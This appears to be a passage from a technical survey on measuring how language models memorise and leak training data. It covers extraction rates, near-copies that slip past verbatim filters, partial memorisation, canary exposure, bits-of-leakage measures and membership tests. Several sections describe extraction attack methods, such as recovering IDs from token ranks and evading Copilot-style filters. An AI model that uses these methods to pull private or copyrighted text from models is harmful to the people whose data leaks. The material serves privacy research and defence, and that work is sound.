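High coverage does not mean that a user could practically obtain the book, because they would need half of it to prompt for the other half. At a probability of 0.1% they would also need about a thousand tries per passage, and they could not tell which output was right. The near-exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel mentioned earlier required a different method. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, so after the first 3,000 tokens the prompts contained nothing that a person had copied from the book. They used beam search,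 a deterministic decoding rule that keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable overall. They also had to insert the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open-weight models lack, but researchers still extracted text from four of them in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The amount varied widely by model and in some cases was nearly an entire book.

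### A price in queries

All of these probabilities depend on the decoding rule the tester picked. Top-40 sampling cannot produce a passage if any of its tokens ranks below 40th. When Liu and colleagues applied the $(n, p)$ measure to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 900,000 windows of web text, the extraction rate levelled off at around 1.5%, even with 100,000 tries. An attacker who can change the decoding settings might extract more.

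Liu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that does not depend on one rule. A model that people can query satisfies $(l, b)$-inextractability if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ expected queries to obtain any protected run of $l$ tokens or more. The defender chooses which texts to protect, such as a set of clinical notes or a novel. The measure supports their argument that good indistinguishability results do not rule out extraction.

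The $b$ comes from cryptography, where people rate ciphers in bits of security. A cipher has $b$ bits of security if every attack that costs $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{p} \ge 2^b$$

With a random 128-bit key, one guess succeeds with probability $1/2^{128}$. A million guesses take a million times as much computation and are a million times as likely to succeed, so the ratio of computation to success probability does not change. This ratio lets cryptographers compare an attack that takes little computation but rarely works with one that takes a lot and usually works.

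For a language model, $n$ tries at a passage succeed with probability $1-(1-p_z)^n$. The ratio of cost to success is lowest for a single try, where it equals $1/p_z$, because further tries are wasted whenever an earlier one has already worked. The level of protection is therefore

$$b = -\log_2 \left(\max_z p_z\right)$$

where $z$ ranges over the protected runs and $p_z$ is now the success probability of the best possible single try. This is a form of min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the best single guess is right. A random nine-digit number has a min-entropy of about 30 bits. If a model produces Alice's ID with probability 0.324, as in the first section, the ID is only about 1.6 bits away from an attacker who knows the right prompt.

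Nobody can try every decoding setting, so Liu and colleagues bound the best possible $p_z$ from the ranks of the correct tokens. Suppose that the correct token is the model's fourth choice. Changing the temperature or cutting off the tail never makes it more probable than the three tokens above it. Those four probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct token's share is at most 1/4. In general, a token of rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, and for a run of $l$ tokens

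$$p_z \le \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

As an example, take a four-digit PIN, 7294, in a model that uses one token per digit. The probabilities are invented:

| Correct digit | Rank | Probability in ordinary sampling | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 1/4 |

In ordinary sampling, the model produces the PIN with probability 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0063, or about once in 159 tries, which is 7.3 bits. Greedy decoding never produces it. The rank bound is 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8, so even the best decoding would need eight tries on average, or 3 bits. Guessing a random PIN blindly would take 10,000 tries on average, or 13.3 bits.

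To reach the bound, an attacker would have to change the settings before every digit, for example allowing only the top choice for the 7 and drawing evenly between the top two for the 2. This requires knowing the rank of each correct digit, and anyone who knows that can read off the PIN. Liu and colleagues accept that no realistic attacker could do this, but they want a conservative estimate.

Their estimator runs the model once over each protected document, using all the preceding text as the prefix, and slides a window of $l$ tokens along it. It assigns each token $1/r$, where $r$ is the token's rank, if the token is among the top choices whose probabilities the service returns (20 in some commercial services), and the ordinary sampling probability otherwise. It multiplies these values within each window, and the highest product determines $b$. Because the ordinary probability can be lower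 than $1/r$, the result is a strict upper bound on extraction across decoding settings only if the calculation uses ranks for the entire vocabulary.

A larger gap is that the definition covers every attacker who can query the model, as a cryptographic definition would, but the estimator covers only one kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues chose the full preceding text because it worked better in their experiments than the alternatives, including prompts optimised by computer. That result describes typical passages, but More and colleagues found passages that could be extracted only with a shorter prefix, and Satvaty and colleagues found others that crossed their threshold only with an added document. A high estimate of $b$ therefore does not prove security.

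At the other extreme, $b$ falls to 0 if every token in even one protected run has rank 1, since greedy decoding then produces that run on the first try. This will nearly always happen with a large model and a large set of protected texts, so it is more informative to measure the share of runs an attacker could extract within a given number of queries. In a test on literary texts by Liu and colleagues, 20% of runs were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B within $2^{32}$ queries. Further training to follow instructions and avoid verbatim reproduction cut this to 0.4%, and limiting the probabilities that the service reveals cut it to 0.03%. Since $2^{32}$ is more than four billion, even the original 20% includes many runs that would take too many queries to be worth extracting.

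### The case for extraction

Extraction needs only the model being examined. Some other definitions of memorisation compare models trained with and without a given text. Carlini and colleagues rejected those definitions because they require hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Cooper and colleagues ran their roughly 3,000 experiments on books without training any models, using 394 days of processor time spread over many machines.

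A successful extraction is also unusually easy to interpret. When a model outputs a long and distinctive passage from its training data, the only plausible explanation is that its weights encode that passage. Short or predictable texts are less conclusive, since a model might produce them without having memorised them. A novelist can compare the output with the book and see what the model has copied, and a person whose phone number appears in an output can understand the harm without statistical analysis.

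## What exact matching misses

An output that fails an exact-match test could be anything from the training text with a misplaced comma to unrelated text. Whether that matters depends on how often models nearly reproduce a training text, and on whether those near misses reveal anything worth protecting.

### Near-copies

GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has an option that blocks suggestions matching public code. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of protection by building a stricter filter, meant to make verbatim copying impossible. Before the model adds each token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a short run of text from the training data. If so, the filter blocks the token and the software picks another.

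The memorised text still came out, slightly altered. The GPT-Neo models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" instead of "and", and then continued with the original. Copilot's filter let through memorised code with the variables renamed.

A model behind such a filter resembles the ciphers that Bellare and Rogaway invented to show flaws in the old definitions. Its extraction rate is zero, so it passes every exact-match test, yet it can output nearly all of a training text. The example is less contrived than the ciphers, because a widely used product relied on the same type of filter.

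Ippolito and colleagues repeated the prefix test without any filter but with a looser standard for a match. They counted any output that scored above 0.75 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. In the worst case, this doubled the measured rate of memorisation. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that it can undercount memorisation or overcount it, since a human judge might not regard every flagged output as a copy.

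A more transparent standard is edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, combine it with generation probabilities. They add up the probabilities of every continuation that lies close enough to the original:

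$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v \,:\, d(v,s) \le \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prefix, $s$ is the true suffix, $d$ is the edit distance and $\varepsilon$ is the number of edits the tester allows. When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary probability of extracting the passage $z$ word for word.

Given the prefix of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix 14.3% of the time, and two slightly different versions 14.8% and 6.7% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the 14.8% version, so the standard test, which requires an exact match, detects no memorisation. Together, the exact suffix and all the versions Cooper and colleagues found within five tokens of it account for 71.6% of outputs.

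The full sum has too many terms to calculate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two places. Estimating the sum by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead adapt beam search. They keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that fall within the tolerance. The total is a lower bound, because the search may drop some near-copies.

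They applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. In the second row of the table, a passage counts if its total probability is at least 0.1%:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits in 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, in the top left corner, finds less than a quarter of what the most tolerant one finds. Coincidental matches let in by the looser standard explain very little of the increase, since the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text from after the model's training data ended, even with five edits allowed.

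For a single passage, the probability of a near-copy can be far higher than the probability of an exact copy. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages that had missed the 0.1% threshold met it once five edits were allowed. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one correct token was outside the model's top 40. One passage missed the threshold only because of a space after a dash. Near-copies of it had a probability of 78%, so it would be odd to say that the model could not reproduce it.

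The proportion that exact matching misses varies between models, so researchers can't correct for it with a single multiplier. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages, and as these models grow, they spread more of their probability over variants of *Gatsby*. Pythia models instead concentrate more of their probability on the exact wording of the Enron emails as they grow. An exact test can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much more one model has memorised than another.

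Looser standards have entered policy debates too. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) defines memorisation as the reproduction of training text verbatim or nearly so. Tolerating a few edits is sensible for prose, but an edit count does not depend on which tokens are wrong. Alice's nine-digit ID may be only three tokens long, so an output could get every digit wrong and still count as a near-copy of the 50-token passage around it, without revealing the one thing Alice wanted to keep private. A test for leakage of the ID therefore has to check those digits separately.

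### A few wrong tokens

A model can also have memorised most of a text and still produce something that looks nothing like it, because one early wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, propose a measure that corrects the model after each mistake. The tester gives the model the true text up to each position in the suffix and checks whether the model's top-ranked token is correct. If the model gets $k$ of the $n$ tokens wrong, the prefix has a $k/n$-correction.

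Their example is Alice's ID, 123 456 789, in a model with one token per digit:

| Prompt | Greedy continuation | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ID is | 000 000 000 | 2 of 9 |
| Alice's ID is 1 | 23 456 666 | 1 of 8 |
| Alice's ID is 123 456 | 666 | 1 of 3 |
| Alice's ID is 123 456 7 | 89 | 0 of 2 |

The first output has every digit wrong, so even a tolerant matching rule would reject it. Yet the model needs correcting only at the 1 and the 7. An attacker who knows that two digits need correcting, but not which two, has 36 ways to choose two positions out of nine and nine other digits to try at each. That leaves 36 × 9 × 9 = 2,916 candidates instead of a billion, a saving of about 18 bits that the output "000 000 000" does not show.

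Chen and Shokri measured $k$ for Pythia 6.9B on 7,000 training sequences from seven parts of the Pile, each with a prefix of more than 100 tokens and a suffix of ten. The model ranked all ten tokens first in 10.5% of cases. It made one mistake in 8.2% and two in 10.6%. Chen and Shokri call all of the other 89.5% partially memorised and conclude that partial memorisation is far more common than verbatim memorisation.

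That conclusion uses "memorisation" too broadly. A model will often rank the right token first in a sentence it has never seen, as with "time" after "once upon a". The most common results were four or five mistakes in ten, and a competent model might do as well on new text. The 89.5% was measured only on training sequences, so it includes an unknown amount of ordinary prediction. A fair count would subtract the model's score on similar text that was not in its training data.

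The same problem affects two trends in their results. The average $k$ falls as models get larger, and is lower for code and mathematics (around 3) than for most prose (around 5). But larger models also predict new text better, and code is more predictable than prose to begin with. Chen and Shokri point out that membership tests work better on the GitHub code than on comments from Hacker News, which is some evidence that memorisation explains part of the difference. The measure is also coarse, because it treats a token ranked a close second the same as one ranked ten-thousandth. The rank bound of Liu and colleagues preserves this distinction.

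Chen and Shokri also tried to recover the full text, using a method that corrects the model's output without access to the original. At each step, it takes the model's 20 most probable tokens and compares their probabilities with those from a much smaller model. Suppose the large model gives "the" a probability of 45% and "Moreau" 40%, while the small one gives them 40% and 1%. "The" is probably just a common word in that position. The large model's high probability for "Moreau" is harder to explain unless the name appeared there in its training data, so the method picks "Moreau".

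On Pythia 6.9B this recovered all ten tokens for 9.1% of the sequences with one mistake and 0.2% of those with two. It could correct at most two mistakes in ten tokens. It also spoiled about 13% of the sequences that greedy decoding gets right, by replacing a correct token. Since sequences with no mistakes were slightly more common than those with one, an attacker who used only this method would probably lose more text than they gained.

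Chen and Shokri's own attack therefore did not recover most of what they call partial memorisation. In roughly a quarter of greedy decoding's mistakes, the correct token was not among the 20 that the attacker could see. But the attack allowed only one attempt at each sequence, and someone who can check guesses against a bank's login page has a much better chance of succeeding. Still, the example of Alice's ID is a better reason to worry about partial leakage than the 89.5% figure.

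### The same content in other words

People who want to protect a document often care about its content rather than its exact wording. A company whose trading rules leak is no better off if the model has renamed the variables. Such leaks are hard to measure in prose because someone has to decide whether two passages mean the same thing. With code, a tester can run both versions and compare what they do.

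Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They picked functions (self-contained pieces of a program) whose logic an author might reasonably want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave each model the first line of a function and the code before it, without any description of what the function should do. An AI agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared the results, including error messages and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

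1. The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Their texts scored below 0.75 on BLEU.
3. A reference model that had not had the same training on that code failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Depending on the model and programming language, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three criteria. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a completely restructured function that gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, with a BLEU score of only 0.26. The reference model's function matched the original on none of the inputs.

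For this model, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code. Of the functions it did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because the overlap consisted of things like comments and boilerplate. Code can therefore partly match the original's wording without revealing anything about the logic its owner wants to protect.

The third condition matters because reference models reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of functions, either because the code was easy to guess or because they had already been trained on it. The comparison is still imperfect. Meeus and colleagues used earlier versions of the same models, or closely related ones, as references, and the models under test had trained on much more than the functions in question. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore come from a general improvement in programming ability.

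It is also unclear whether the models had memorised particular texts. The Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data that did much the same thing in different words, compared with about 14 for other functions. The model may have learned the logic from the many variants, in which case removing any one of them would have made little difference. The owner of a secret algorithm could still object to its appearing in the output, but searching for a single training text would then be the wrong way to test for the leak.

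Models can also leak personal data without reproducing the text that contained it. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on invented biographies that included personal details, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details through chat. Better verbatim memorisation did not necessarily lead to more leakage. A smaller model could leak more than a larger one if it was better at using the information it had learned, and some kinds of detail leaked more easily than others. In initial experiments for *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked what the people in those chats were like.

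In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing for leakage. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, secrets that researchers plant in training data to measure leakage. Each canary was the record of a fictional patient who took a drug with an invented name, such as Mabsartinib. One test gave the model the record up to the drug's name and measured how strongly the model predicted that name. The other asked the model which medication starting with M the patient had received.

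Across many ways of preparing the data and training the models, the two scores generally rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.85 for the two models. But among the settings where the completion test found the most leakage, the correlations dropped to 0.39 and 0.05. Some of the drop occurs because correlations usually shrink over only part of a range. Still, the completion test was much better at separating leaky models from safe ones than at predicting which of two leaky models would answer a question better.

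Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 paraphrase every record before training, changing the wording but keeping the medical facts, including the drug. Given the original record up to the drug, one of the two models fine-tuned on the paraphrases still ranked the right name above 6,300 invented alternatives for 12 of the 100 patients. Before fine-tuning, it did so for none. Because this model had never trained on the original records, searching its outputs for long exact copies of them would be a poor way to look for the leak.

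### Hints in the prompt

Looser tests make it easier to mistake a good guess for memorisation. A model that has read the name Maria Lopez can suggest maria.lopez@gmail.com without ever having seen that address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guesses like this explain many reports of leaked personal data.

Luo and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data, in 32 languages. For each item, they measured how much of it the prompt already contained, using the longest shared run of characters. Given the text that preceded each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for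 phone numbers. Many of the prompts for the recovered phone numbers included a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only the items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Prompts that gave the model a person's name or other details, but not the original text, produced even fewer hits. About 80% of the email addresses recovered this way were at Gmail, and they closely followed their owners' names. In cryptographic terms, these addresses had a high prior, because anyone who knew the name and the usual pattern could have guessed them, so the model's output added little information.

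Limiting hints also excludes addresses that a model has memorised but that happen to contain their owner's name. Luo and colleagues make a better argument by comparing addresses from inside and outside the training data. The more of an address the prompt revealed, the higher the probability the models assigned to it, and this relationship was much the same for both sets. If the models had memorised many of the training addresses, the relationship should have differed between the two sets.

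This weakens the evidence for widespread leakage of personal data from pretraining, the main stage of training, which uses huge amounts of general text. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in the position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that even verbatim copying of pretraining data is an overstated threat to privacy, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. If they are right, near misses on such text should worry people even less.

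But hints cannot explain how the models produced the invented drug names. Zhao and colleagues' question revealed the first letter, but their completion test did not, and no naming convention would lead a model to Mabsartinib. Before fine-tuning, the probability of producing the right name was below one in 100 billion. After fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B produced a drug name 16% of the time if it had appeared in a single record, and 99% of the time if it had appeared in 64 copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needed more repetition, with its rate rising from about once in 37,000 tries for a single record to 69% for 64 copies. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient records therefore faces a very different risk from a company whose web crawl happened to include someone's phone number.

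## Measuring partial leakage in bits

In Chen and Shokri's example, knowing that the model gets two digits wrong saves an attacker about 18 bits in guessing Alice's ID. Each bit saved halves the number of candidates the attacker has to try. Counting bits gives a finer scale than asking whether a tester can extract the ID or tell it apart from another number. But the count makes sense only if the tester knows the prior, which is how hard the secret was to guess without the model, and the easiest way to know that is to invent the secret.

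### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues take a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", fill the blank at random and add the result to the training data as a canary. After training, they check how strongly the model favours the chosen number over others that could have filled the blank. Grammar and general knowledge don't help predict a random number, so a much higher probability for the chosen one is a sign of memorisation. The tester can also plant some canaries once and others hundreds of times to learn how many repetitions it takes for a secret to leak.

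Their score, exposure, depends on where the secret ranks when the tester sorts all the candidates by probability, starting with the most probable. If there are $N$ candidates and the true one is in position $r$,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Alice's ID is one of a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. If the model ranks her ID 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. If greedy decoding outputs a different number, an extraction test records a failure, but an attacker who can read the probabilities and check guesses will still reach the right ID on the thousandth try. Without the model, the attacker would need about 500 million tries on average.

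An exposure of 1 is not evidence of memorisation, because a model that has never seen the ID will rank it in the top half of the list half the time. Even an exposure of 5 occurs by chance in about one in 32 canaries, so testers need to plant many of them.

A secret can have the maximum exposure and still not appear in the model's output. The canary 281265017, which Carlini and colleagues planted, was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number. But the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. To recover such canaries, they wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial numbers first. It found one after about 100,000 queries, whereas trying every number would have taken a billion.

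Ranking every candidate is slow, so *The Secret Sharer* usually estimates exposure from a random sample. If the secret is more probable than every candidate in the sample, the paper fits a curve to the sample's probabilities and extrapolates. An estimate can therefore exceed the theoretical maximum, which helps to distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. For canaries with about 30 bits of randomness, the search for the secret always succeeded when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

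Below that point, exposure can detect leaks that an extraction test misses. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees and examined ten social security and credit card numbers that the emails already contained. The search extracted three, and the other seven had exposures of 10 to 36 bits. One of the seven, a social security number, had an exposure of 22 bits, which ranks it about 240th out of a billion possible numbers.

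Exposure can also distinguish training methods that look equally safe. The search failed on a model that Carlini and colleagues trained with a basic optimiser and on seven that they trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. The canary's exposure was 9.5 bits in the first model but only 1.1 to 3.6 bits in the other seven.

The score is easy to misread because it measures rank, not probability. Google tested Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails, by planting canaries among more than a billion training sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the search to find it. Carlini and colleagues say the model was therefore 1,000 times more likely to generate the canary than another random phrase. But an exposure of 10 means that the canary ranked in the top thousandth of the candidates,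 and its probability could have been twice or a million times that of a typical phrase.

For the same reason, Alice's ID has an exposure of 29.9 bits whether a model outputs it once in three tries or once in a million, as long as no other number is more probable. Exposure is the better guide to how long an attacker with a ranked list will need to find the ID, but generation probability better predicts whether a user will see it.

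### Different kinds of bits

"Bits leaked" sounds like a single quantity, but people have defined it in ways that can disagree enormously. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, shows this with two simple programs. Each receives a random secret, which we can take to be 128 bits long, and prints something that an attacker can read:

- The one-in-eight program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints the number 1.
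- The 17-bit program always prints the last 17 bits of the secret.

The usual measure at the time was mutual information, the average drop in the number of bits needed to specify the secret once the attacker has seen the output. The one-in-eight program reveals 128 bits an eighth of the time, which contributes 16 bits to the average. The rest of the time, the attacker learns only that the last three bits are not all 0, which adds 0.17 bits. The total of 16.17 bits makes this program look slightly safer than the 17-bit program.

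Yet an attacker who sees the output of the one-in-eight program can name the entire secret an eighth of the time. The 17-bit program leaves 111 bits unknown, so a single guess succeeds with probability $1/2^{111}$. Smith therefore measures leakage by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If $V$ is that chance, the min-entropy leakage is

$$\text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{V_{\text{after seeing the output}}}{V_{\text{before}}}$$

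Before seeing any output, the attacker has a $1/2^{128}$ chance of guessing the secret. The one-in-eight program raises this to $1/2^3$, so it leaks 125 bits. The 17-bit program raises it to $1/2^{111}$, so it leaks 17 bits.

Smith accepts that no single number can cover every threat. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret also leaks 125 bits by this measure. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer that program, because it always narrows the secret down to eight candidates. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the attacker might prefer the one-in-eight program, because its output shows whether a guess is safe.

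Equally small leaks can also add up differently when an attacker asks repeated questions. By Smith's measure, checking whether a password equals a guess leaks one bit, and so does checking whether it is larger than the guess. But thirty well-chosen "larger than" questions are enough to find any nine-digit number, while thirty "equal to" questions will almost never find it.

These differences carry over to language models. Two models, each trained on the IDs of many people like Alice, could leak information in different ways. The first ranks each person's ID at a random position in the top 1,000, which leaks something about everybody. The second reveals a few people's IDs completely: it ranks the correct ID first for one person in 1,000 and at a random position among the billion candidates for everyone else. The attacker cannot tell which people are affected.

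| Measure | Something about everybody | Everything about a few |
|---|---|---|
| Median exposure | 20.9 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Mutual information per ID | 19.9 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage per ID | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |

The median exposure and the mutual information both make the model in the right-hand column look harmless, although its top guess is correct for one person in a thousand. Min-entropy leakage reflects this, but it is the same for both models, so it doesn't show that an attacker with 1,000 guesses per person could get everyone's ID from the other model. Real models seem closer to the right-hand column, given how unevenly Llama 3.1 70B memorised the books that Cooper and colleagues tested. For such models, the highest exposures are more informative than the median.

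### Counting bits by compression

Exposure requires a list of candidates, which a paragraph of ordinary prose does not have. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model helps to compress a text. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can compress it, storing a text of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a model gives Alice's ID a probability of 0.324, the ID takes up 1.6 bits instead of 29.9, so the model saves 28.3 bits.

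A good model will also compress text that it has never seen, such as the 31-digit value of $2^{100}$ if it can do arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore separate unintended memorisation, which is information about a specific dataset, from generalisation, which is knowledge of the process that produced the data. A second model, called the reference, stands in for that general knowledge. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is

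$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

Suppose a sentence takes up 60 bits under the reference and 45 under the model being tested. The model has then memorised 15 bits of it. If the sentence takes up 30 bits under both, the model has memorised none.

To measure how much a model can memorise in total, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences, where there is nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they enlarged the dataset, the total each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

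If this holds for much larger models, one with eight billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text, that is 0.002 bits per token, so the model can't memorise all of the text. This limit doesn't protect Alice's data or any other particular text, though, because 29 billion bits is enough to store more than 900 million nine-digit numbers.

The experiments on real text showed leakage that extraction missed. In some cases, greedy decoding extracted nothing, but a simple membership test scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5.

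Later measurements of capacity have given quite different results. *Linger and Lose* (2026), a study of knowledge in low-precision models, applied the same type of measure to facts about invented people and found 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter for its 16-bit models. Another estimator gave results lower by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 on the same models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the capacity test with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

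In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could recall all of a set of random facts. They argue that earlier studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, tuned and trained their models too little to reach full capacity. But their result for larger sets of facts, 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, is lower than the 3.6 reported by Morris and colleagues, so undertraining in the earlier study cannot explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, whereas the compression measure also counts partial knowledge. Bits per parameter seems to depend on the task and the training as well as on the model.

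The compression measure can miss partial knowledge, because it records zero memorisation unless a sequence's encoding is shorter than the reference. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports an example with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. Each random sequence contained 704 bits, but one existing model needed 1,068 bits to encode it, because the model's predictions were suited to ordinary language. Training an adapter on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits, even for random sequences it had not seen. No training sequence fell below the 704-bit reference, so the measured memorisation was zero. It would also have been zero for a sequence that training had brought down to 710 bits.

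### Where the prior comes from

All these measures compare what an attacker can guess with the model and without it. The tester knows exactly how likely an attacker is to guess a canary's secret without the model, because the tester chose the secret at random. With natural text, people can disagree about this prior probability, and the number of bits can change greatly depending on which value is used.

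If a model ranks the address maria.lopez@gmail.com from the previous section first among all 11-character combinations of letters and dots that could come before the @ sign, the exposure is 52 bits. If the candidates are instead the ten most common ways to turn Maria Lopez's name into an address, the exposure is 3.3 bits. The model is the same in both cases, and the figures differ only because of what the attacker is assumed to have known already.

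Using a reference model makes this choice less visible but does not remove it. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used references whose training data included the text under test. If a reference has itself memorised part of a text, that part is counted as general knowledge and the estimate of memorisation is too low. A weak reference causes the opposite error, because the tested model's ordinary skill at predicting language is counted as memorisation.

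Hartmann and colleagues doubt that there is a clear line between memorisation and generalisation, but they describe a good test for a single record, which is to train another model on the same data without that record. If an attacker can infer Alice's diagnosis from the original model but not from the second, the original had memorised it. Such retraining is impractical for a large model. Liu and colleagues say that the prior for natural language typically cannot be estimated accurately, which is one reason their measure, inextractability, uses the absolute probability of output instead.

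This objection is serious if we report that a model has memorised exactly 15 bits of somebody's letter, but less serious if we compare models. Suppose the letter takes 45 bits under one version of a model and 55 under a version with a privacy defence. The defence has reduced the measured memorisation by 10 bits, whichever reference we use, as long as both versions compress the letter better than the reference does. The comparison works best when the two versions predict unseen text about equally well, because otherwise the 10 bits could partly reflect a loss of general ability.

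Measuring extraction also requires a prior. When Morris and colleagues made the training set large enough, greedy decoding completed training texts about as often as texts from outside the training data. They concluded that generalisation explained all the remaining successes. The prior matters little for long, distinctive passages. It matters more for short or predictable ones, and testers can estimate it there from similar text that the model never saw.

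Canaries have a known prior, but it is hard to know what their exposure implies about real records. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to classify bank customers' questions. They added canaries that linked invented customers to random four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4 bits. When they trained the model on a mixture in which other canaries appeared up to 64 times, the ones that appeared four times reached the maximum. (The mixture also contained more canary text overall, which may account for some of the increase.)

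Exposure also depended on when the canary appeared in training and on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. When the learning rate stayed constant, moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.7 to 13.3 bits. When the learning rate fell during training, the same move lowered the median from 8.8 to 1.3 bits.

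The secret's context had a particularly large effect. If the customer's message contained the code, so that the model only had to copy it into the reply, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. If the message hid the code, 16 appearances were enough to reach the maximum. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their results do not directly calibrate the risk of extracting natural private records. A developer who wants to use canaries to estimate the leakage of customers' phone numbers should therefore plant them in the same places, and in the same way, as the real numbers appear.

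## Membership tests and what they can show

Like a canary, a membership test has a known prior. A coin decides whether a whole text goes into the training data, so a blind guess is right half the time, however predictable the text is. The game closely follows the one for ciphers:

| | Cipher game | Membership game |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The referee generates a key | The referee collects a set of training texts |
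| The two cases | The attacker picks two messages of equal length | The referee draws one more text from the same source |
| The coin | It decides which message the referee encrypts | It decides whether the extra text joins the training data before the referee trains the model |
| What the attacker gets | The ciphertext | The extra text, and the ability to query the model |
| The guess | Which message the referee encrypted | Whether the model trained on the text |

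*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant in which the referee trains the model first, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw a text from inside or outside the training data. In both versions the referee draws the text, whereas the attacker in the cipher game can look for the pair of messages easiest to tell apart. Membership results are therefore averages over many texts, and can hide large differences between individual texts.

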